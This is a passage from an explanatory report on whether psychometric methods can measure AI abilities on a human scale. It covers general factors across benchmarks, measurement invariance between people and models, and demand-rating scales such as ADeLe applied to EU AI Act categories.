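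Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of professional or tool-using work, including GDPval, measure something that the academic ones don't. The four formed no separate factor under a rule fixed before the analysis. Zhu then hid each of the four in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement is small, and it reversed with another family of prediction methods, which did worse overall. Still, it suggests that a strict rule can yield one factor even when the scores contain a little more information than one factor captures.

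Other studies keep more factors. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using the Kaiser rule and a target for the total variation explained. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied two versions of parallel analysis to eight safety benchmarks, and one kept two factors while the other kept three. A regulator who wanted to use such studies to count AI abilities would first have to choose a counting rule.

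### Correcting for size and date

Models differ in a way that people don't. A language model has a known number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and models with more parameters generally do better on most tasks. In the 591-model study, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis can therefore mistake size for an ability. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.82 with each other and at 0.8 with size. Among models of equal size, their correlation would be

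(0.82 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.5.

Computer scientists instead summarize a model's scores as principal components and relate these to the computation used in training. Kearns objects that principal components do not account for measurement error, so they also reflect peculiarities of the particular benchmarks used. The thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn produce its scores, with some error.

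Kearns tested this on a large set of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The new model fit better than ordinary factor analysis after adjusting for its complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. The new model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the computer scientists' method did. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the average for humans, although the tests were different.

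The companies behind the most advanced models rarely publish their size, so Zhu corrected for release date instead. The leading factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The margin of error on that 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is unclear from this sample. Krakauer made a similar correction to a smaller set of scores, and the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. In both studies one component still passed parallel analysis, so the steady improvement of models over time doesn't account for all of the overlap between benchmarks. It does make the overlap look larger than it is among models released at the same time. The corrections may also remove some real differences in ability, because newer and larger models are better at most tasks.

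### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that it has. The study collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of its main benchmarks. The figure of 90 percent comes from those 19. Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

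| Period | Models | First component | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

On this reading, the general factor was strongest while every company was taking the same approach, training larger models on more data. It weakened as companies began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

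The last figure, 64 percent, can't support that conclusion. Krakauer ran parallel analysis, which estimates how large a component can arise by chance, on the two middle periods. With seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component reaches 64 percent about one time in twenty. It would do so more often with four models, so 64 percent is weak evidence of any general factor, let alone of a change in one. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

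The earlier fall from 92 to 80 percent also rests on very few models. A correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven has an interval of roughly zero to 0.96. The fall may be real, but samples this small could easily produce it by chance. Zhu's 79 percent for mid-2026 does not suggest that the general factor has continued to shrink, although it comes from different benchmarks and from models released over a longer period.

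Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the arithmetic would produce about that average even without a trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average, and these must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −1/4.

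After the correction, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and scores in school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. This suggests two smaller clusters beneath the general factor, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out procedures, but a sample of 19 models is too small to establish them.

### Tests of basic abilities

Most of these studies rely on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other text-based work. The general factor might look different if the tests covered other abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test taker finds the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In a spatial memory test, the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the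 test taker works out a sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when it changes.

They gave these tests to ten models, most of them released in 2025. A model's overall result correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 general benchmarks, which is roughly what one would expect if there were a general factor. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. GPT-5 solved 28 percent of the picture puzzles, while Qwen3-VL-235B, a Chinese model with a lower general score, solved 49 percent. People had averaged 81 percent in an earlier study. For these ten models, general scores were almost no help in predicting results on the picture puzzles. But with so few models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with anything from −0.57 to 0.68, so it doesn't show that visual reasoning is a separate ability.

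The models and people also had trouble with different things. On a text version of Raven's matrices, made of letters and symbols, people averaged 43 percent and GPT-5 scored 54 percent. In the spatial memory test, people's errors came mostly from forgetting which boxes they had opened. When they could see a record of their moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero when the boxes appeared only as a picture. On the memory and card-sorting tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored lower on the same versions that people did. Newer models would score higher, but vision was still their main weakness on Humanity's First Exam.

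Creative tasks, in contrast, produced another strong single factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity, and one factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation. Removing the effect of fluid reasoning lowered this only to 76.8 percent. The paper concludes that creativity is more than fluid reasoning. This result does not settle whether creativity is separate from general ability, which includes much besides fluid reasoning.

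### The results beside the human figure

| Study | Sample | Method | Share of the largest factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Many test batteries | Various | 40–60% | A general factor above several broad abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis | 33% | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | 66% | 1 general, 1 smaller |
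| Kearns, before correcting for size | Open LLM Leaderboard | Factor analysis | 72% of common variation | 1 dominant |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% (77% after correcting for date) | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Principal components | 79% | 1 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, 6 areas of creativity | One factor extracted | 81.5% | 1 |
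| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 8 safety benchmarks | Factor analysis | Not given | 2 or 3 |

The 33 percent in the second row is low because the study divided the variation among three factors. With 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, a first principal component would account for at least 58 percent of the variation in the same scores, near the top of the human range. So in all the studies, models that do well on one benchmark of ability tend to do well on others, and this tendency is at least as strong as it is in people.

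Even a strong general factor predicts any single ability only roughly. If it accounts for 75 percent of the variation in scores on a test, the typical error in predicting a model's score is √0.25, or half a standard deviation. A model that is one standard deviation above other models on the general factor could score anywhere from slightly below their average to almost two standard deviations above it. The prediction also compares the model only with other models, all of which could score below the median person even on a test that correlates strongly with the general factor.

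The studies found between one and eight factors, depending on the models, the tests and the counting rule. It is even less clear whether these factors match human broad abilities. Only Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a set of CHC abilities directly, and they failed, perhaps because existing benchmarks measure those abilities poorly. Of the factors in the 2023 study, comprehension and reasoning have rough human counterparts, but next-word prediction has no obvious place in CHC theory. None of the large analyses included tests of auditory processing, processing speed or how well a system learns and retains new material, so they can't show whether those abilities rise with the rest.

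## Why a general factor in AI scores may not be the human one

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but that alone doesn't make their general factor the same as the human one, *g*. The size of a factor depends on which models the researchers compared, and several different causes can produce the same correlations. Even if machines have a general ability, a given test score could reflect more of it in a person than in a machine. A regulator who wants to place machines on a human scale has to address all these problems.

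### Which models are in the sample

AI scores could rise and fall together without a common ability, because of how models are selected or trained. Psychologists who norm a test can draw unrelated people from a population described by a census. There is no such census of AI models, and Kearns doubts that it even makes sense to speak of a population of them. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes within months. Developers also train on much the same internet text and, as Krakauer points out, know the benchmarks in advance and work to raise their scores on them.

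Many models are also closely related. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that many of them derive from very few base models. Suppose a sample of 600 models consists of 20 families of 30, and family membership accounts for 80 percent of the variation on every benchmark. A correlation between two benchmarks is then about as uncertain as one calculated from 31 unrelated models (600 / (1 + 29 × 0.8²)). If the correlation is 0.73, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.86, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for 600 unrelated models.

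Ilić and Gignac pruned near-copies to get their main sample of 591 models. They got very similar results with less strictly pruned samples of 1,599 and 2,415, so near-copies probably didn't create their general factor. But they pruned largely by comparing names and parameter counts, and two models with quite different names can still share a base model.

### A general factor made of release dates

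Relatives in a sample mainly make a correlation less certain, but a shared trend is worse because it raises every correlation. Five benchmarks might have nothing in common except that newer models do better on all of them. If each correlates with release date at √0.8, or about 0.89, every pair of benchmarks correlates at √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. The first component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so it accounts for 4.2/5, or 84 percent, of the variation, well above the 40 to 60 percent typical of people.

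Now compare only models released on the same day. The correlation between any two of the benchmarks becomes

(0.8 − 0.89 × 0.89) / (1 − 0.8) = 0,

and the five components account for 20 percent each. The general factor has vanished because it never consisted of anything but the date. Children show the same effect. In a group aged 5 to 15, vocabulary correlates with shoe size, which is one reason why IQ tests compare children with others of their own age.

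Real benchmarks have more in common than these five. When Krakauer and Zhu corrected for release date, the general factor shrank but did not disappear. Something else must connect the scores, but it could as easily be shared training data or the size of the developers' budgets as a shared ability.

The apparent strength of a general factor also depends partly on how the leaderboard reports scores. When Kearns analyzed raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variation. Kearns then stretched the scale near the level of pure guessing and near 100 percent, where a small gain in marks can require a large gain in ability. On a yes-or-no test, the new scale puts 75 percent at 0, 95 percent at 2.2 and 99 percent at 3.9. Even without any correction for model size, this change replaced the dominant factor with three that accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. These three can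 correlate with one another, so there may still be a general factor above them.

### Correlations without a common cause

Sampling theory, mutualism (both described earlier) and process overlap theory all explain the positive manifold without a single underlying ability. They have different implications for machines.

In Thomson's sampling theory, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small elements of the mind, or bonds. A machine's bonds might be the facts, phrases and routines it learns in training. Most benchmarks require a model to read English, follow instructions and answer in a set format, so they probably share many bonds. If Thomson was right, a regulator could reasonably extend results from one written exam to another, but they would be a poor guide to a task that uses other bonds, such as judging distances in a photograph.

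Mutualism holds that abilities strengthen one another as they develop. Take two abilities with unrelated natural limits, and let each settle at its own limit plus a quarter of the other's level. Their correlation will be

2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²) = 0.47,

which is about the human average, even though nothing caused both abilities. If machines work this way, their scores should become more correlated in the course of training, and extra training in one skill should improve others. Researchers could check this directly. As Sühr and colleagues point out, they can change a model's training data or context and observe what happens to its scores, which they could hardly do with a child.

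In their process overlap theory, the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway propose that many tests depend on the same few general processes, such as attention and working memory, which act as bottlenecks. A machine might have different bottlenecks. Suppose a model reads 40 percent of diagrams correctly and reasons correctly about 95 percent of those. It will solve 38 percent of diagram problems. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 40 percent, while reading 95 percent of diagrams correctly would raise it to about 90 percent. On this theory, removing one bottleneck could improve many scores at once, and correlations among older models would be a poor guide to the next one.

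Krakauer tested whether the structure of AI scores reflects something lasting about how the models work by checking whether the same benchmarks stayed correlated over time. After removing the first component, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.92 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.13 among seven released in the following six months. Other correlations were more stable, including a negative one between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. Krakauer concludes that the broad split between reasoning and carrying out procedures is lasting, while the finer structure depends on which models are in the sample. Seven models per period are too few to be confident of either conclusion.

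### What a shared scale requires

To place a machine on a human scale, an evaluator needs to know that the test works in the same way for both. In factor analysis, a test taker's scores follow the equation

x = τ + Λη + ε.

This is the earlier factor equation in different letters, with η (eta) for the abilities, Λ (lambda) for the loadings and ε (epsilon) for what is specific to each test. The new term, τ (tau), holds the intercepts, which are the expected scores of somebody whose ability is zero, where zero is usually set at the human average. Studies of correlations can ignore τ, because adding ten points to everybody's score doesn't change a correlation.

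Measurement invariance is the condition that this relationship is the same in both groups. In the formal definition that Sühr and colleagues use, two test takers with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check it in steps, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What an evaluator can then compare |
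|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which abilities | The general pattern of abilities |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each group, such as the gap between two machines |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of ability in the two groups |
| Strict | The error variation as well | Levels of ability, with equal precision in both groups |

A claim that a machine is human-level requires the scalar step. Suppose the average person scores 20 on a reasoning test, and each standard deviation of ability adds 5 points. A person who scores 26 is 1.2 standard deviations above average, at the 88th percentile. But suppose machines have practiced on millions of similar puzzles, so their intercept is 26. A machine that scores 26 then has only average reasoning ability and belongs at the 50th percentile. If another machine scores 31, the evaluator can still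 correctly conclude that it is one standard deviation ahead of the first, because the loadings are the same. Only the comparison with people, which a human-level trigger depends on, is wrong.

An evaluator can sometimes detect a shifted intercept by comparing several tests of the same ability. Suppose four tests all have a human intercept of 20 and a loading of 5, and a machine scores 25, 25, 25 and 35. The first three scores imply an ability of 1 and the last implies 3, so the fourth test is probably about 10 points too easy for machines. If practice had raised all four scores by 10 points, however, the evaluator could not distinguish practice from ability using the scores alone and would need other evidence, such as results on a kind of puzzle that no developer had seen.

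Researchers also cannot estimate loadings from one machine taking a test once, because loadings describe how scores vary across a group. They have to test many models, which again raises the question of which ones to include, or test one model many times and treat its answers as if they came from different people. Sühr and colleagues report that the field has not agreed on either approach.

### One total, different items

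The same problem can arise within a single test. Suppose a person and a machine take a test of ten word problems and ten picture puzzles:

| | Word problems (of 10) | Picture puzzles (of 10) | Total (of 20) | Expected total with 15 word problems and 5 picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Machine | 10 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

The machine and the person both score 12, but the machine would do much worse at reading an X-ray and much better at summarizing a contract. A test maker could put either one ahead by changing the mix of items.

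Psychologists look for such items with a method called differential item functioning. They match test takers from two groups by total score, then compare how often each group gets a particular item right. If 80 percent of people with a total of 12 solve a puzzle, and machines with the same total solve it in 40 percent of runs, the odds of success are 4 to 1 for people and 2 to 3 for machines. People's odds are six times as good, so the item doesn't work the same way for both. The groups' totals alone can't show whether the items are fair. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method, explains that two groups can have different totals on a test whose items are all fair. Totals can also come out equal when some items favor one group and others favor the other.

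The method works best when only a few items favor one group, because it uses the total score to match the groups. If half the items favor machines and half favor people, as in the table, the total no longer reflects the same ability in both groups, and the evaluator needs another way to match them.

### Tests of invariance between people and models

Work on cognitive tests has mostly compared people and models item by item. For example, *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares chatbots with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relative motion. On one item that 87 percent of the students got right, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97 percent of its runs. The paper traces these errors to an artifact of the English translation. They are therefore poor evidence about the model's grasp of physics, and a regulator would be mistaken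 to count them as a gap in ability.

People and models also differ on well-worded questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that large models are good at picking the right answer but bad at predicting which wrong answers attract people. On reading comprehension, the models' confidence in the right answer correlated fairly well with how easy people found the question. On history questions the results were mixed, and some correlations were strongly negative, meaning the models were more confident on questions people found harder. A history test that runs from easy to hard for people may therefore not do so for a model.

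*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applied the full method to human learners and six chatbots on a high-school chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the flagged items to identify the features that make a problem unusually easy or hard for AI. This is useful to regulators because it suggests where a total score is likely to mislead.

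Even among machines, the same feature of a question can have opposite effects in different parts of one test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 14 million answers from 1,000 language models to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. More names of people, places and things made science and mathematics questions harder, but helped models retrieve the answer in other subjects.

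The most thorough tests of invariance concern personality, for which researchers have a huge amount of human data. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. It contains opposite statements, such as being outgoing and being reserved, and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. The researchers measured the tendency to agree with both on a scale where a balanced person scores 0 and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than those of 89 percent of people.

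Sühr and colleagues then had each language model answer a second questionnaire 100 times as different invented people, and checked whether the answers fit the five-factor model of human personality. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard, human answers reached 0.90 when the five-factor model split each trait into three narrower ones. The best result for a language model was 0.61. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human data to about the usual standard, but the calculation produced no solution for any language model. The language models' fit was too poor for the researchers to go on to compare loadings and intercepts.

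Llama 2's answers fit the human model very badly, yet their reliability was 0.94, higher than the 0.87 for people. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a test was highly reliable for its system even if the scores didn't measure what they measure in people.

Sühr and colleagues report in *Position* that one item from the same questionnaire, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among 470 people but only 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore accounts for 36 percent of the variation in people's answers to this item and 6 percent of the variation in the model's.

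Those models are old, and newer ones may imitate people better. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a more recent study of 50 language models and 45 human questionnaires, started from earlier evidence of such mismatches and looked for the dimensions on which the models themselves differ. One component accounts for 47.1 percent of the differences between the models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) still compares models with people, calculating how many standard deviations separate the models' answers from those of 603,322 people, but it explicitly does not assume measurement invariance.

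Unlike reasoning tests, personality questionnaires have no right answers, so a failure there doesn't prove that reasoning tests fail too. The item-by-item results give some reason to expect trouble with cognitive tests, but they fall far short of a check of loadings and intercepts across a broad battery, such as one covering the ten broad abilities of CHC theory. Until someone does that check, a machine's percentile on a human ability scale rests on an untested assumption.

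### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues conclude in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't indicate death as it would in a person.

They argue, in part, that human-like results are too easy to get. People's average scores on personality traits lie near the middle of a five-point scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. If half the statements are reverse-scored, a program that gives the same answer to everything will score exactly 3, which is within that range. Agreement between AI benchmarks is also weak evidence that they measure intelligence, since scores on all of them might reflect the amount of computation used in training.

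They also doubt that a comparison between people and models on one task holds for another. When researchers rebuild a benchmark with new questions, models usually keep their ranking, but the ranking is reliable only for models trained on the same data. People and models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats people on one test may lose to them on the next. For example, a person who passes the bar exam may be a mediocre lawyer but is unlikely to invent cases by accident. GPT-4 passed the exam in 2023, and a federal judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

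The AI-specific tests that Sühr and colleagues propose don't yet have a foundation either. They list several open questions, including whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, what a representative sample would be, and which traits are worth measuring in a machine. Settling such questions can take decades, and a regulator with a statute to enforce can't wait that long. For example, psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory is distinct from short-term memory, and the evidence was still building up in 1999.

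### When task performance is enough

Defenders of human tests can reasonably reply that a legal trigger may not need a shared ability. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, and regulators can write a safety rule for machines that lift over 500 kilograms without showing that a forklift's strength is the same trait as a person's. Similarly, if a law covers systems that match or exceed people on most tasks, the evaluator can give both the same tasks and count those on which the system does at least as well.

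The argument holds when the evaluator draws the tasks at random from the whole universe of tasks, because the conclusion then rests on the random draw rather than on any factor behind the scores. If half the universe consists of word problems and half of picture puzzles, the person and the machine that each scored 12 out of 20 have the same estimated pass rate, 60 percent, even if they passed different tasks. The evaluator can include an item from a human test if it belongs in the universe and the developer hasn't trained the system on the answer.

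Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks are valuable for ranking models, and that comparing models with people can provide insight into what the models can do. But they object to treating the scores as measurements of intelligence or personality. A statute can avoid that objection through its wording. S. 2604 refers to matching "human intelligence", so an expert witness could testify that the machine has no intelligence. The human-performance condition in S. 2938 refers to domains and tasks, so the witness would have less to dispute.

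The reply fails when a regulator uses a few tests to predict performance on untested tasks. Suppose people's scores on a reasoning test correlate at 0.7 with how well they learn a new job over several weeks. Someone two standard deviations above average in reasoning will, on average, be 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, standard deviations above average in learning, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71. This person has about a 97 percent chance of learning the job better than the average person.

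Now a machine gets the same reasoning score, and the regulator skips the learning test because it would take weeks. If learning and reasoning are unrelated in machines, and machines' learning averages one standard deviation below people's with the same spread, the true chance that this machine learns at least as well as the average person is 16 percent. (These figures are invented, though the invented profile used earlier also assumed weak learning.) Inferring the machine's learning from its reasoning score is like assuming that a forklift can climb stairs because a person who can lift 200 kilograms almost certainly can.

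A regulator could instead base the prediction on results from other machines. This is more defensible because it does not assume that machines resemble people, but someone must first test many machines on both tasks, and the results may stop applying when developers change their methods. In the example with five benchmarks, a score on one predicts a score on another very well across several years of releases, because newer models are better at everything, but it has no predictive value among models released in the same month. A regulator usually has to judge the newest models, and a developer could at any time release a specialized model that does not follow the trend.

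High correlations also leave more room for error than they seem to. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reports a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics and ability in the other subjects. Yet selecting the top 50 models by total score would miss 22 percent of the models that should be chosen for science and mathematics. Models near a cutoff have similar scores, so even a small difference between two abilities can put a model on the wrong side.

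The reply is also of little use for a law that counts abilities instead of tasks. If a rule requires human level in six of the ten broad abilities, the evaluator has to show that a set of puzzles measures fluid reasoning in a machine, and that the machine's score means the same thing as a person's. That requires scalar invariance for each ability, and testing for it requires human norms and a sample of models. A rule about tasks needs only a fair sample of tasks and a fair test, though it may need hundreds of tasks where an ability test would use a few dozen items. To use fewer tasks without assuming that machines share the human factors, an evaluator could rate how much each task demands of particular abilities and check how high a demand the system can meet.

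## Rating what tasks demand instead of norming on people

An evaluator who rates the demands of tasks can describe what a system can do without comparing it with anyone. Psychologists call this criterion-referenced measurement because it ties a score to a described standard of performance. In a driving test, for example, an applicant passes by parking and stopping safely, however well other applicants drive. An IQ test, by contrast, is norm-referenced because its scores describe a person's position among other people.

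A criterion-referenced scale needs no norm sample, and its levels don't change when people get better or worse at a test. But somebody has to define each level, and a law about "human-level" AI still has to specify which level counts as human.

### Rubrics for rating a question

The most developed scales of this kind for AI come from Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). ADeLe has 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level.

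| Group | What the rubrics rate |
|---|---|
| Eleven abilities | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; spotting relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Five areas of knowledge | Natural, social, formal and applied sciences; everyday knowledge |
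| Two other sources of difficulty | How unusual the question is; how long it takes |

The last two rubrics cover things that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is familiarity, since a system may answer a familiar question from memory. The other is the amount of work. If one question contains ten easy sums, a system that gets each sum right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four options.

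A question can demand a lot of one ability and little or none of another. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It rated 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics, for a total of nearly 290,000 ratings.

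The ratings help explain why one system can get very different scores on tests meant to measure the same thing. On two tests of mathematical reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 90.5 percent of the problems in GSM8K but only 13.3 percent of those in the hard half of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K problem is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 1 for logic, while the hard OlymMATH problems are around level 4 or 5. The ratings also show how loosely benchmarks fit their labels. One set of civil service exam questions is labeled as a test of logical reasoning, but it had a good spread of levels only in knowledge of the applied and social sciences.

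### Reading an ability from a success curve

Suppose a system answers 500 logic questions, 100 at each level. (The numbers are invented.)

| Demand for logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 100 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 |

The evaluator includes a question only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand for logic. The evaluator would leave out a level-3 logic puzzle that requires level-4 chemistry, because a wrong answer might be due to the chemistry.

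The evaluator then fits an S-shaped curve to the five results. In its simplest form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>d − a</sup>),

where d is the demand and a is the system's ability. (The full method also estimates how steep the curve is.) With a = 4, the formula reproduces all five results. When demand equals ability, the chance of success is 50 percent, so an ability of 4 means that the system solves half of the level-4 questions, not nearly all of them. Zhou and colleagues actually report the area under the curve, which comes to almost the same number, 4.02 in this case.

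The ability score doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. The system got 333 of 500 questions right, or 67 percent. If the evaluator added 500 more level-5 questions, the percentage would fall to about 47, but the curve and the ability score would stay the same. This removes much of the bias from test makers keeping only the questions that models fail. The score can't account for kinds of task missing from the test, and ADeLe so far contains nothing with images, sound or physical movement.

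The choice of a 50 percent convention matters for a legal threshold. The same system, rated 4 under that convention, reaches 90 percent success only at level 1.8 (4 − ln 9). A regulator might use 4 if concerned about what a system can do at its best, or 1.8 if concerned about dependable work.

Zhou and colleagues also want ratios on the scale to be meaningful, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They say that doubling the demand halves the log odds of success, but the logistic curve they fit doesn't have that property. For the system above, the log odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so they fall by 1 per level instead of halving each time the level doubles. A rule could reasonably require a certain level, but it shouldn't treat a score of 4 as twice the ability of a score of 2.

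Scores near the top of the scale are less certain. The best models in the study answered many level-5 questions correctly, so their scores are extrapolated beyond 5. To make the fitted curve fall, Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero at level 20, and they give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. Today's leading systems are far stronger, and placing them accurately on the scale will require good questions at level 6 and above.

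### Predicting results on unseen tasks

A regulator can test only a small share of all cognitive tasks, and demand ratings are attractive mainly because they might predict how a model will do on the rest. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 19 ratings alone. They measured the predictor's accuracy with AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Pure guessing scores 0.5.

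On new questions from familiar tasks, the predictor based on the ratings averaged 0.84, about as good as a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions. On tasks absent from the training data, the ratings scored 0.81, the language model 0.79 and a simpler method based on word averages 0.74. On benchmarks held out entirely from training, the ratings fell to 0.75 and the other two methods dropped much further. Once the ratings existed, a laptop processor could handle a model's data in about four seconds, while the language model took around 300 hours on a specialized chip.

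To find out which ratings did the work, Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise with some of them removed:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Abilities and knowledge only | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Three ratings unrelated to any particular ability achieve more than half of the improvement over guessing on new benchmarks. The ability and knowledge ratings predict better, so they contain useful information. But good predictions don't prove that each rubric measures the ability it is named after, because a logic rating could work partly by picking out long or unusual questions.

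An AUROC of 0.75 also means that the predictor ranks one pair in four wrongly. That is good enough for deciding which model to send a question to, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later study, uses the ratings in a similar way to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. But such a prediction would be weak evidence in court that a system can do a particular untested task. Even the new benchmarks consisted of text questions with checkable answers, so the results don't show whether the ratings can predict how a system would handle a month of bookkeeping.

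### The AI Act's "general-purpose" category

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is about as hard to measure as "most cognitive tasks". Burden, Pacchiardi and two colleagues (2025) propose measuring it with ADeLe, which all four also worked on. They wrote their study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

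They begin with a list of 14 abilities and keep the four they consider most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The evaluator finds a model's ability in each domain, averages the results into one measure of generality and compares that with a threshold. Burden and colleagues also consider counting the domains in which a model passes. (A companion study deals with the Act's stricter category, for models with high-impact capabilities.)

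They don't recommend a threshold, but they show what would happen to 15 models at various levels. Seven of the models are enough to see the pattern:

| Model | Average ability | Passes at 3.5? | At 4.0? | At 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
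| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.2, 11 billion parameters | 2.63 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |

Of the 15 models, eight pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 fits people's intuitions about which models are truly general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, but it scores 3.90 in their results, just below that threshold.

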